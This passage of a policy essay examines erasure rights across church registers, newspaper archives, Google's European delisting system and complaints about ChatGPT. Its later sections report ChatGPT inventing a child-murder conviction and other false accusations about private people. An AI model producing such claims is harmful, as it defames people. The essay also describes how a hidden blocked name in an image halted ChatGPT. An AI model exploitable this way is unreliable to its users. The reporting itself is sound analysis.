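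Supporters of JM's position see the issue more simply. Espace de Libertés' *Débaptisation* (2026), from the magazine of a Belgian secular organisation, carries a headline to the effect that nobody is above the law, not even the Church. Medina also took seriously the distress a person may feel when an organisation he rejects keeps his details. According to fxneumann's *Löschen aus dem Taufbuch* (2026), COMECE accepted in its November reply that courts cannot dismiss such distress, but warned that if a truthful record is upsetting enough to require erasure, many other historical records would have to be erased too.

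This warning overstates what Medina proposed. Medina wants a national court to look at each person's reasons and at the harm a refusal would do, so distress would not automatically be enough. But the bishops are right that the reasoning would be hard to confine to churches. Schools, hospitals and clubs also hold truthful records of people who want nothing more to do with them.

### What an archive loses

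The worry that clearing records falsifies history combines several objections, and they need different answers.

Goldman argues that if reports of an arrest become defamatory once prosecutors drop the case, the public can no longer monitor its own government. Suppose a journalist wanted to know how often the local police raid a house and prosecutors later drop the charges, as in Martin's case. The courts would be little help, because Connecticut erases the files of those cases. The newspaper stories may be the only remaining evidence. Most of this evidence would survive if the newspapers removed the arrested person's name and kept the date, the officers and the charges. But the journalist would have trouble finding people to interview, and could not tell whether five raids had targeted one family or several.

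Another objection is that nobody can predict how a record will be useful. The priest who wrote JM's name in 1955 was not thinking about pension claims or disputed inheritances, but registers now help to settle both. The Belgian courts found that the report of G.'s crash had no historical interest. That was reasonable in 2013, but they could only guess whether it would still be true in 2080. Historians of ordinary life depend on material that seemed trivial when someone wrote it down, and family historians need names above all. In Good Morning Gloucester's *Boston Globe's Fresh Start Initiative* (2021), a family historian recalls first reacting to the *Globe*'s plan with "Hey, wait a minute", then having second thoughts after thinking of friends whose lives an old story had affected.

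The last objection is that removals add up. One missing name does no noticeable damage, but if thousands of people ask for their names to be removed over the decades, and well-informed people ask more often, readers of the archive will gradually get the impression that poorer and less educated people committed most of the minor crimes. That distortion would be hard to detect afterwards, because an anonymised story gives few clues about who asked. It also gives even someone who cares only about history a reason to prefer general rules to individual requests.

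The usual reply is that the source still exists in a restricted form. The *Globe* can keep a full story while making it harder to find, and a library may hold the printed *Le Soir* of 1994. Sealing a criminal record also keeps a restricted copy. Without Michigan's sealed copies, legislators would know much less about whether clearing records is safe. Historians and supporters of expungement should both want states to keep sealed copies of cleared records.

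This reply holds only if the newspaper changes the public copy and keeps an intact reference copy. At the hearing before the European Court of Human Rights, Hurbain's representative said that *Le Soir* had a public online archive and a closed "master archive", and that the newspaper had removed G.'s name from both. The Belgian government and G. disputed part of this, telling the court that people could still reach the full article through an internal search in late 2021, eight years after the first order. So either the newspaper had altered its own reference copy, which G.'s privacy did not require, or it had not fully carried out the order.

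The *Le Soir* story survives in the many printed copies distributed in 1994. A story published only online would have no such copies, and neither does the register in Ghent, which is a single handwritten book. If the diocese blacks out JM's name and keeps no closed copy elsewhere, the information is gone. In its fourth question, the Brussels court asked whether it matters that a register is a unique record of historical facts. It seems that it should, because erasing the only copy of something is a bigger step than restricting one of many.

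A newsroom could meet much of the objection by keeping the original story in a closed archive and noting on the public page when it changed the story. Researchers could then apply to see the original, as they do with sealed government papers. Still, a closed copy helps only people who already know what to ask for. Someone browsing, or following a name from one document to the next, will not find it.

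### A model is not the archive

If OpenAI stops ChatGPT from mentioning G., the article in *Le Soir* and the library's copy stay the same. A historian writing about the 1994 crash would need to check the newspaper anyway, because a model may merge two people or fill a gap with a guess. Removing information from a model therefore damages the historical record less than removing it from an archive, and the seventh *Hurbain* criterion, the effect on press freedom, is a weaker reason to refuse.

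AI companies would also find it hard to argue that their models are archives. Under Medina's test, archiving rests on a legal duty to keep records. A company that trains a chatbot on news stories normally has no duty to preserve any of them, and it replaces its models every few months. A national library that trained a model to help readers search its collection would have a better argument, although the model would still be a finding aid to the archive. AI companies could still invoke the separate exception for freedom of expression and information.

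However, the tools people use to find a story can matter as much as the story itself, because few people read old newspapers from beginning to end. If most people come to look up the past by asking chatbots, a story that chatbots never mention will be nearly as lost to them as one that a newspaper has deleted. The *Globe*'s committee can read the newspaper's own story and decide how visible to make it, but a chatbot company that blocks a name may hide reports from dozens of newspapers whose editors may never hear of it.

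A provider could protect G. when a user asks about him by name and still answer questions about the crash, with a link to the article. A landlord who types in G.'s name is checking up on a person, whereas someone who asks about fatal crashes in Belgium in 1994 is researching an event and may have good reasons to want the newspaper's full account. This approach resembles delisting, which the *Hurbain* dissenters preferred. An output filter can distinguish the two requests, at least roughly, because it can take the user's question into account. Retraining or unlearning changes what the model has learned, so it tends to remove the connection between G. and the crash for both users.

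A filter, then, is often the better remedy for preserving history, while someone concerned only with privacy would usually prefer that the model had never learned the name. The filter seems a fair compromise for a hosted chatbot, but it does not work for a model that anyone can download, since users can run the model without it. The provider would also have to decide whether the filter covers web pages that the chatbot finds while answering. If it does, it hides the path to the archive as well as what the model learned, so it needs a stronger justification.

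One of the arguments that defeated Martin is also weaker when applied to a chatbot. The stories about her were dated, and the judges trusted readers to know that an arrest in 2010 might not have led to a conviction. A chatbot's answer reads as current and often omits the date of its source. If it tells a landlord in 2026 that Martin "faces drug charges", that is false, and even "police arrested Martin for drug offences" suggests that nothing important happened afterwards. The American rulings protect accurate accounts of the past, but it is not clear that they protect an undated summary.

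The usual fix is to add information, as the *Globe* does when it updates a story and as French parishes do when they write in the margin of a register. The chatbot would mention the date and report that prosecutors dropped the case. Connecticut's erasure makes that harder, because a chatbot that searches the web for the outcome will find the newspaper reports of the arrest but no court record of the dismissal. Martin would have to supply her own proof. For the woman with the theft conviction, an added note does not help much, because every correct account of the expungement mentions the theft.

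After a removal, a chatbot might withhold a fact or state a false one. In *G.D. v. Kenny*, the judges distinguished between the person with an expunged conviction, who may deny it, and everyone else, who need not. A chatbot that declines to discuss a private person's past withholds something, as a court clerk does with a sealed file. One that tells a landlord "she has never been convicted" makes a false statement that only she was legally allowed to make. An unlearned model might do worse by giving another plausible Belgian name when asked who drove the car in 1994. Withholding the real name would make the past harder to look up, but naming the wrong driver would falsify it and give another person reason to complain.

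## Google's decisions on requests to delist search results

Since 2014, people in Europe have been able to ask search engines to delist pages from searches for their name. Google had received more than 1.7 million of these requests by early 2025. Its system is the closest precedent for AI companies, because a private company makes the first decision, and regulators and courts usually step in only when somebody complains.

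### An auction notice in *La Vanguardia*

The Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* once advertised the forced sale of Mario Costeja González's property over his social security debts. Years later, a Google search for his name brought up the notice. He asked the newspaper to stop showing it, but the newspaper refused, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain*. Digital Watch's *Google Spain SL and Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección* reports that he went to Spain's data-protection authority in 2010, which rejected his complaint about the website but upheld the one about Google. The authority ordered Google to withdraw his data from its index and prevent future access to them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CJEU Judgment Google v AEPD* (2014), and Google challenged the order.

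In May 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that a search engine is responsible for what it does with personal data on other people's pages. A person who wants a result delisted asks the search engine first and, if it refuses, can take the matter to the authorities (European Court of Justice, 2014). The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that, under the ruling, the person's privacy rights override, "as a rule", both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for the person's name. There can be exceptions for particular reasons, such as the person's role in public life.

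The claimant did not have to show that the auction notice was false or that the newspaper had been wrong to print it. This starting point is more generous to claimants than the one in *Hurbain*, where the European Court of Human Rights began from the principle that press archives should remain intact. The difference makes sense because delisting leaves the archive unchanged.

### From the web form to a court

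The woman with the theft conviction could use this procedure, because she lives in France. According to Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*, she fills in a web form, then software sorts the request and may decide it if the case is straightforward. Google's staff or outside contractors review the other requests, and they can pass difficult ones to senior employees and lawyers. This is a change from 2019, when Google employees reported that people made every decision.

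Google first checks whether the request is complete, whether the requester has a connection to a European country, and whether the page contains their name and appears in search results for it. It then weighs whether the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive against any public interest in finding it by searching that name. Google tends to favour delisting when a conviction is "spent", meaning that it no longer counts against the person under local rehabilitation law, though it also considers the crime and how long ago it happened. It is unclear whether Google would treat an American court's expungement order the same way in France.

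If Google agrees, a search for her name will no longer show the page, but a search for the shop and the year of the theft still can. If it refuses, Google emails her a brief explanation, and she can complain to the data-protection authority.

A Swedish case shows how long delisting can take after Google refuses a request. The newspaper *Sydsvenskan* had published an article about crimes that someone allegedly committed and a continuing investigation. Google refused to delist it, and the person complained to Datainspektionen, then the Swedish data-protection authority. Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2020) describes what followed. In May 2015 the authority opened an investigation of Google, which came to include 13 such refusals. Two years later it ordered Google to delist results in five of the cases. Google appealed the order on the *Sydsvenskan* article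 and lost in a Stockholm court on 2 May 2018. When the authority checked in June, after tips from the public, a search for the person's name still brought up a link. The newspaper's site had also republished the text at a new address, and Google's routine required a new request for that address.

Another of the five complainants had asked Google to delist a forum thread that collected details of the person's religion, mental health and sex life. Google delisted the thread's first page but left another whose address differed only by the characters "p2", arguing that the complainant had not specifically asked for that page to be delisted. The complainant filed a new request in October 2018, and Google delisted the page that day.

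Google requires exact web addresses, which at least gives everyone something definite to check. People who send requests to a chatbot company have no equivalent to cite, because the chatbot can word the same fact in any number of ways.

### What people ask for and how often Google agrees

Google's transparency report, *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, counted 1,728,375 requests up to 16 February 2025, covering 6,809,234 pages. Google had delisted 51.3% of the pages it had finished reviewing. It received about 177,000 requests in 2024, roughly 50% more than in 2019. People-search sites cause trouble in Europe as well as in New Jersey, but Europeans can ask Google to delist their pages. The site with the most delisted pages was mrkoll.se, a Swedish people-search service, where Google had delisted 57,541 of the 77,213 pages requested.

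The best source for details of the requests is still *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), which analysed about 3.2 million pages that 502,648 requesters had asked Google to delist by May 2019. The researchers all worked for Google, which gave them access to data that outsiders have never seen. Google had agreed to delist 44.5% of the pages. From 2016 its reviewers also recorded what each page contained.

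| What the page contained | Share of requested pages | Share of these that Google delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Home address, contact details or personal images | 7.7% | 96.8% |
| Health, sexual orientation, beliefs, ethnicity or political affiliation | 2.5% | 92.6% |
| Crime, outside a professional role | 8.6% | 48.2% |
| The requester's own posts and writing | 9.2% | 34.4% |
| Ordinary professional information | 23.9% | 20.7% |
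| Crime in a professional role | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Political activity or criticism of it | 3.5% | 3.4% |

Most of the remaining pages did not name the requester, and Google delisted all of those. Both crime categories include acquittals, so 48.2% is not the success rate for people with convictions, which may well be lower. Still, the gap between the two categories is large, with Google far more willing to delist pages about a theft from a shop than pages about a theft from a client.

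News sites accounted for 18.5% of the requested pages, and Google delisted about a third of those news pages. News sites' share of requested pages was 33% in Italy, 26% in Britain, 12% in France and about 10% in Germany. Bertram and colleagues connect these differences with reporting habits, since French and German newspapers more often leave names out of crime stories, which gives fewer people a reason to request delisting later.

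The thousand most active requesters, 0.2% of the total, submitted 16.3% of the pages and obtained 23.4% of the delistings. Many were law firms and reputation-management companies acting for clients. These figures imply that Google agreed to about 64% of the pages this group submitted, compared with about 41% for everyone else. The professionals may have argued better or concentrated on easy cases such as directory listings. They were probably also less likely to make mistakes on the form. Since 2016, Google had rejected about a quarter of the pages because of errors such as an incomplete address.

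Thirty-five percent of requesters asked about only one page. Requesting delisting is much easier than petitioning for expungement in Michigan, because there is no fee or hearing, and after January 2017 Google decided on half of the pages within six days. Experienced help still seems to benefit requesters. Nobody knows how many people had good grounds for a request and never made one.

### Who can ask

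Private individuals have made up more than 90% of requesters in Google's transparency report since 2016. Bertram and colleagues found that Google agreed to delist 46.5% of the pages submitted by private individuals and 77.2% of those submitted for minors. Disputes over standing mostly concern other kinds of requesters.

Public figures can request delisting, but Google weighs their public role against them. It delisted 37.7% of the pages submitted by celebrities and other prominent people, and 13.2% of those submitted by politicians and officials. In one of Google's published examples, a Bulgarian politician asked it to delist 11 articles and blog posts from 2012 that reported allegedly illegal professional conduct and mentioned the politician's sexual orientation, which the politician had already disclosed in a book. Google refused for all 11. It also refused a request from someone who had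 been involved in important historical events in South America and who said the pages put their own and their family's stability at risk. Historians have reason to welcome the second decision, although Google's summary is too short to show how serious the risk was.

Companies have no standing to request delisting. They asked Google to delist 40,575 pages between 2016 and 2019, and Google delisted none of them. But a company's directors can ask on their own behalf, which may have much the same effect if most people look up the firm by its founder's name.

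Requests from relatives of the dead are harder to judge. The GDPR protects only living people, but countries can make their own rules about the dead, and Google agreed to delist 24.3% of the pages in this group. Manatt's *Remember the Right to Be Forgotten?* describes a Finnish widow who wanted Google to delist a forum page accusing her late husband of several sex crimes. Google agreed, citing Finnish data-protection law. Her husband could no longer answer the accusations, which supports her request. But anyone he had harmed might have wanted the page to stay easy to find, and the procedure gave them no part in the decision.

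*Google Deletes 170K URLs From Search Database Due to EU Privacy Rules* (Lemos, 2014) reports that Google granted an Italian woman's request to remove accounts of her husband's murder from searches for her name. Delisting works well for people who, like her, appear in a story about somebody else, because the accounts still appear in searches for the murderer. Removing her name from the newspaper would change the story for every reader.

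### Two businessmen with spent convictions

In 2018, two men convicted in England of business-related crimes many years earlier took Google to the High Court in London. Both convictions were spent under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, so the law treated the men as if they had never been convicted. Mr Justice Warby kept their names secret because naming them in a public judgment would have defeated the purpose of their claims. *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2018) summarises the ruling.

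| | NT1 | NT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Conspiracy to account falsely | Conspiracy to carry out surveillance |
| Sentence | Four years in prison | Six months in prison |
| Attitude to the conviction | Denied guilt at trial and showed no remorse | Pleaded guilty and expressed genuine remorse |
| Current work | Still in business, where his honesty mattered | In a quite different field |
| Complaints of inaccuracy | Six, all rejected | One, upheld |
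| Result | Links stay | Google must delist |

A spent conviction therefore counted in each man's favour but did not decide the case. When NT1 was sentenced, his term was too long for the conviction ever to become spent, but Parliament later changed the rules. Warby gave this limited weight and found that NT1 had misled the public and the court since leaving prison. The links could help warn people who might deal with NT1, whereas NT2's customers had no comparable need.

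The decision resembles a Michigan set-aside hearing, in which the judge considers how the person has behaved since the conviction. Supporters of expungement can fairly object that Parliament had decided people should no longer have to prove they have changed after a certain time, yet NT1 had to prove it anyway. One reply is that Parliament regulated what the law may hold against a person, but did not promise that customers would be unable to find out about the conviction. The New Jersey judges reasoned similarly about G.D., though English law gives more weight to privacy.

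Much depended on the two men's credibility. Warby heard both give evidence and believed NT2 on most disputed points. A Google reviewer working from a web form and some attachments could hardly have reached the same view of either man. Although Google had been wrong to refuse NT2's request, Warby awarded him no compensation because the company had taken reasonable care.

### Proving that a page is false

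When someone says that a page is wrong, the search engine usually has no way of knowing whether they are right. Two managers of a group of investment companies told Google that articles criticising the group's investment model contained false claims, and Google replied that it could not tell whether they did. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union who had to prove what. The Court answered in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-460/20* (2022), known as *TU and RE v Google*.

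The requester must show that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. She needs to provide only the evidence she can reasonably be expected to find, and she does not have to sue the publisher first. Google does not have to look for facts she hasn't supplied. If her evidence makes the error obvious, Google must delist the result, and freedom of expression no longer weighs against delisting. If the error is not obvious and no court has ruled on it, Google may refuse, but she must then be able to go to a regulator or a court that can investigate. If she tells Google that she has started proceedings over the disputed information, Google must warn its users about them.

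This division of work seems sensible, since Google handles the clear cases quickly and a body with powers to investigate handles the rest. But the requester still carries the burden while the case is open, and it is hard to prove that something never happened. For example, a man accused of fraud in an article may have no document showing that he didn't commit it.

The managers had also complained about photos, which Google displayed as thumbnails in an image search without the articles they came from. The judges treated this as a separate and particularly serious interference. Google must judge a thumbnail by the information that it and any text right beside it give the viewer, not by the value of the article. A chatbot also takes material out of its original context. If courts applied the same reasoning, a company could not defend a chatbot's sentence about someone simply by pointing to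 the good newspaper article it was based on.

### How far a delisting reaches

According to 5RB's *Google v CNIL*, the French regulator CNIL served notice on Google to delist results from every version of its search engine in the world, and Google refused. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely sided with Google in 2019. Under its *Judgment in Case C-507/17*, a search engine must delist results on its versions for all member states and discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through its other versions, but EU law does not require it to delist them worldwide. *Google v. CNIL*, an analysis in European Papers, points out that the judgment still gives some legitimacy to global delisting.

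Google removes results from all its European sites and uses location data to hide them on google.com from people in the requester's own country. In the example on Google's help page, a result delisted for a British requester stays visible to people outside Britain who use a non-European version of the site. If Google does the same for a French requester, someone in Spain could find the result by switching to google.com. This may not satisfy the duty to discourage such searches.

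Worldwide removal would protect the woman better, but it would also let European regulators decide what Americans can find about a conviction by an American court. Other governments could make the same demand for worse reasons. Bertram and colleagues found that requests were mostly local. For nearly all of the 30 news sites people most often asked about, people in the site's own country accounted for at least 87% of the requested pages. Removal across Europe is therefore probably enough for most people, though not for someone who has moved from Michigan to France.

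### Google as judge

Before the 2014 ruling, the Court's adviser on Costeja's case warned against this arrangement in *Opinion of Advocate General Jääskinen* (Jääskinen, 2013). According to an online encyclopedia article, *Google Spain v AEPD and Mario Costeja González*, he predicted that if search engines had to decide case by case, they would either remove links automatically whenever someone objected or receive more requests than they could manage.

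Google refuses about half of the delisting requests it receives and has kept up with the volume, though it now relies partly on software. The fear that it would remove links automatically was reasonable, because a company that wants to avoid trouble has good reason to give in to whoever complains. *Google Spain v. Gonzáles* (2025), a reposted article from 2014, mentions that copyright owners were then sending Google 6 to 8 million removal requests a week, and that Google had granted 97% of such requests in the second half of 2011. In the first months of delisting, the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mail* complained that their articles were disappearing from search results, and ITPro's *Google responds to BBC "right to be forgotten" blunder* reports that Google admitted it had been too keen to agree to requests.

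The more lasting objection is that Google hears only one side. The requester explains why the page should be delisted, but the journalist who wrote it, the victim it mentions and future readers who might need it do not take part, and Google has little stake in defending any particular article. Google also publishes only short summaries of selected decisions, which do not amount to anything like case law. *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* (2025), a book chapter from the early years of delisting, concluded from 23 such summaries that Google was doing a reasonable job but could be more open about how it did so.

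Defenders of the system reply that regulators and courts can overrule Google. Datainspektionen overruled Google in five of the 13 refusals it examined, and Warby did the same in NT2's case. People with strong cases are more likely to complain, so five in 13 is not a reliable estimate of Google's error rate, but it shows that a complaint can succeed.

This reply is weaker than it looks because few cases reach regulators or courts, and nearly all that do concern requests Google refused. *Freedom of expression and 'right to be forgotten' cases in the Netherlands* (2025), another reposted article, counted two Dutch court cases by 2015, when Google had already received more than 17,000 requests from the country. When Google grants a request that it should have rejected, the requester has no reason to complain, and the publisher may not know. Regulators and courts therefore mostly correct Google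 towards removing more, and people who worry about the historical record have no comparable way to challenge removals.

Even so, sending every request to a court would be worse for most requesters. Courts could not hold 177,000 hearings a year, and many people would give up, as most eligible people in Michigan did. For home addresses and medical details, where Google grants more than 90% of requests, a hearing would mostly add delay. Letting Google decide is harder to defend for crimes, especially those committed at work, because these cases depend on the sort of evidence that Warby heard.

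### Telling the publisher

Telling the publisher about a delisting lets someone object if it is wrong. Google did this from the start, without naming the requester. But Fortune (2014) reports that when Google told *The New York Times* it was removing links to five of its articles, the newspaper published a story about the removals. Data-protection authorities objected that such stories risked drawing attention back to the people who were trying to be forgotten.

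Datainspektionen ruled in March 2020 that the notices were unlawful. If a page names only one person, the publisher knows who made the request. If it names several, the publisher can find the requester by searching Google for each name to see which one no longer brings up the page. The authority also objected to the web form, which made people accept, before they could send a request, that Google might inform the publisher. It thought this was likely to deter some people from asking.

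Google argued that the notices let publishers delete the original page and helped correct bad decisions. Datainspektionen replied that a publisher cannot tell whether a decision was wrong without knowing what the requester had told Google, and that some site owners would respond by republishing the material at a new address. It fined Google 75 million kronor. According to IAPP's *Swedish DPA fines Google in RTBF case*, 50 million was for the notices and the wording on the form, and 25 million was for the delays over the newspaper article and the forum thread.

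Swedish courts upheld most of Google's fine. Edvardsen reports in *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case* that the first court upheld the 50 million kronor part and cut the 25 million kronor part to 2 million. An appeal court reduced the total again in November 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *IMY investigation of Google LLC concerning data processing and compliance*. MLex's *Google’s Swedish GDPR fine becomes final after appeal fails at top court* (2022) puts the final fine at 50 million kronor, then about $4.8 million.

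Google still notifies publishers when it delists one of their pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024) reports that these notices no longer identify the page. A site owner can still ask Google to reconsider, but it is hard to see how an editor with half a million articles would use that right. The privacy argument against the old notices is strong, but the only party with both the knowledge and the motive to challenge a wrong delisting no longer learns which page was delisted.

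Even without notices, outsiders can sometimes discover what Google has removed. *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (2016), by Xue and colleagues, examined 283 news pages that media organisations had publicly identified as delisted. According to Bertram and colleagues, 221 of them concerned sexual assault, murder, terrorism and other crimes. Those pages are not typical of all delistings, because the media organisations chose to publicise them. Xue and colleagues also showed that third parties could work out which links had been delisted. This is possible because, as Datainspektionen pointed out, a page disappears only from searches for the requester's own name. Similarly, people can compare two versions of an AI model to learn what the developer removed.

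According to *Google Spain v. Gonzáles*, Google shows a notice about possible removals on the results for most names, whether or not it has removed anything, so the notice does not reveal who has had results removed. A chatbot could similarly use the same wording whenever it declines to discuss a private person's past.

Public statistics carry less risk, but nobody outside Google can check them. Bertram and colleagues could not publish the pages behind their figures without exposing the requesters. In December 2019, Google disclosed in *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes* that a calculation error had inflated its count by 65,063 pages. The error was small, and Google corrected it openly, but an outside auditor might have found it sooner.

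### Forged and misleading evidence

Some requesters lie. Bertram and colleagues describe a man with two convictions for domestic violence within five years. He told Google that every page concerned his first conviction, which was spent. The reviewers noticed that some of the pages concerned the second and refused the request.

In another case, Google's reviewers did not notice at first that documents were forged. A businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent Google documents that appeared to show he had later been acquitted, and it delisted 150 pages. He then asked it to delist reports of a new conviction, for forging court documents about his acquittal. The reviewers checked his earlier documents again, saw that they were forged and restored all 150 pages. The pages might still be delisted if he had not made the second request.

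The American law professor Eugene Volokh has documented the same problem in the United States, where people have used forged or fraudulently obtained court orders to get material taken down. Court documents are the obvious thing to forge because, under *TU and RE*, a judicial finding that a page is inaccurate makes the search engine's duty to delist it even clearer, and OpenAI also accepts court decisions as authoritative evidence. Google and OpenAI could ask the court named on a document to confirm it, but if the case has been expunged, the clerk may have to say that no such case exists.

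Stricter checks would also make the procedure slower and more intimidating for honest people. The businessman's deception depended on secrecy as much as on the forgery, because any reporter who had followed his trial would probably have questioned the acquittal, but Google had no reason to consult one.

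## Complaints about what ChatGPT says of named people

When someone asks Google to delist a page, reviewers can read it. A complaint about ChatGPT may concern a claim that nobody ever published, because language models can invent claims. The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two such complaints against OpenAI, one about a birth date and one about a murder. Both were still open in late 2026.

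### A date that OpenAI would not correct

ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to show him the data it held about him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. It also did not disclose what data it processed about him, where the data came from or who received them.

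A wrong birthday does little harm, but it is a good test of whether a company can correct anything at all, because the requester can prove the right date with a passport and the public has no interest in the wrong one. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, concluded that nobody should use a system to generate data about individuals if it cannot produce accurate results. Taken literally, this would rule out chatbot answers about ministers and judges too, since no current model is always right. It is easier to defend noyb's narrower point that if ChatGPT lacked the date, it should have answered that it didn't have it.

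noyb complained to the Austrian data-protection authority on 29 April 2024. It asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, to order it to answer the request for data and to fine it. The group's log, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows what happened next. In May the authority tried to get the two sides to settle, and warned that it would otherwise send the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. In June OpenAI sent an answer that noyb considered incomplete. In July the authority withheld a letter from OpenAI as confidential, although it had already sent noyb the whole text. By January 2025 the case had reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission. A list of the group's cases, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in October 2026, nearly two and a half years after noyb filed it.

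### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with no public role, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces the answer he got when he asked ChatGPT who he was. According to that answer, two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and he was sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder their brother.

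The crime was invented, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. These details would make the story more convincing to a neighbour. They may also mean that the model had learned something about him. It could have guessed that he had three sons, but the correct town is harder to explain by chance.

Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got a standard reply. On 20 March 2025 noyb complained on his behalf to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian authority, under a GDPR rule that lets non-profit groups represent individuals. The group asked Datatilsynet to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust the model to produce accurate results about him. It also wanted OpenAI to restrict its use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

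In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI responded that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. noyb accepted that a newer version, which could search the web, was less likely to repeat the story, but noted that the original conversation still existed. An update that happens to stop a falsehood also differs from a correction, because Holmen has no assurance that the next version won't produce falsehoods about him.

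noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that this was no isolated case, since ChatGPT had earlier accused other people falsely of corruption and child abuse. That shows the problem recurs, but it gives no rate. Nobody knows how often ChatGPT produces such stories about private people, most of whom will never ask it about themselves.

### Sent to Ireland

Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main establishment normally leads on cases about that company across Europe. noyb tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway by complaining only about OpenAI's American company, arguing that people in San Francisco made the decisions about the model. OpenAI's Dublin office had opened in September 2023, and noyb found only 22 employees there on LinkedIn, most of them in sales or customer support. The complaint accused OpenAI of using that office to get the "protection by inaction"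 of the Irish regulator.

The attempt failed, and by the end of June 2025 the Irish commission had become the lead authority, according to noyb's record of the case. The case was still pending in November 2026, twenty months after noyb filed it.

Italy's authority acted on its own in November 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* reports that the judgment depends almost entirely on one procedural point, whether the authority was competent to act. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one GDPR fine in this field, which no longer stands. The ruling makes it riskier for a national authority to bypass Ireland, but it does not settle whether a false story about someone like Holmen breaks the law.

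One smaller complaint was resolved in Dublin. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. Dissatisfied with the answer, the person complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. According to its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), the commission wrote to OpenAI in September 2024, and within three weeks OpenAI sent the person a fuller answer and a copy of the data it held. The person was still dissatisfied and objected to the use of their data for training.

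OpenAI replied that its training data are not indexed by person. It said it could search for a specific identifier but had found no trace of the person's verified email address. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. The commission then invited the person to object, heard nothing, and closed the case in May 2025.

The commission counted the complainant's silence as agreement. That may be right, but the complainant had been pursuing the matter for almost two years and could equally have given up. The published record is still useful because other people can learn from it what to ask for, what OpenAI can search and what it will promise, without learning the complainant's name.

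### The names that ended a conversation

OpenAI had warned that it could block a name only by blocking everything about the person, and this proved accurate. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Users soon found three more: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

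The cause was a fixed filter outside the model, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). When one of the names appeared, the filter stopped the answer, showed an error message and closed the chat. The same names worked normally in the versions OpenAI offers to software developers. Ars Technica traces the filter to the case of Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had produced the false statement that Hood went to prison for bribery; he had actually exposed wrongdoing at a company. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

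It is less clear how the other names got on the list. Turley wrote publicly about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT had invented about him, but he did not sue, and he says OpenAI never contacted him. Zittrain had not asked for any removal. Mark Walters, who did sue OpenAI for defamation, was not on the list.

OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block. As for the other names, a spokesman told *The New York Times* that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and that the company does not comment on individual cases (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024).

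A name filter affects everyone who shares the name. Hundreds or thousands of people are probably called David Mayer, and none of them could use ChatGPT to edit a CV that included their name. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not get help sorting a class list. One David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023, had spent years with frozen payments and disrupted travel because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the watch list had anything to do with the block, so his family could not find out.

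When ChatGPT blocks a name, readers lose accurate information as well as false claims. Someone who asked about Hood could no longer learn from ChatGPT that he was a whistleblower, which is presumably the fact he would most like people to know. Turley complained that ChatGPT had made false claims about him and then "effectively erased" him. Readers also could not tell from the error message whether the cause was a privacy decision or a technical fault. When *The New York Times* asked ChatGPT about the earlier block on "David Mayer", it could not explain it.

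Secrecy did not protect privacy very well. Within days people had worked out the list of blocked names by trying different ones, and Reddit users were speculating, without evidence, that David Mayer de Rothschild had arranged the block on his name. A hidden filter can therefore bring suspicion on someone who never asked to be blocked.

Blocking names can also help people who want to interfere with the chatbot. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the AI company Scale AI, put the name "David Mayer" in barely visible letters on an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website could add a blocked name to its pages to keep ChatGPT from reading them.

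Without publishing the names it filters, OpenAI could publish its rules for adding a name, tell the person concerned, and tell users that privacy restrictions may apply. It could also let namesakes report a problem. Turley and Zittrain would then at least have known why their names were filtered.

### What OpenAI does with a request now

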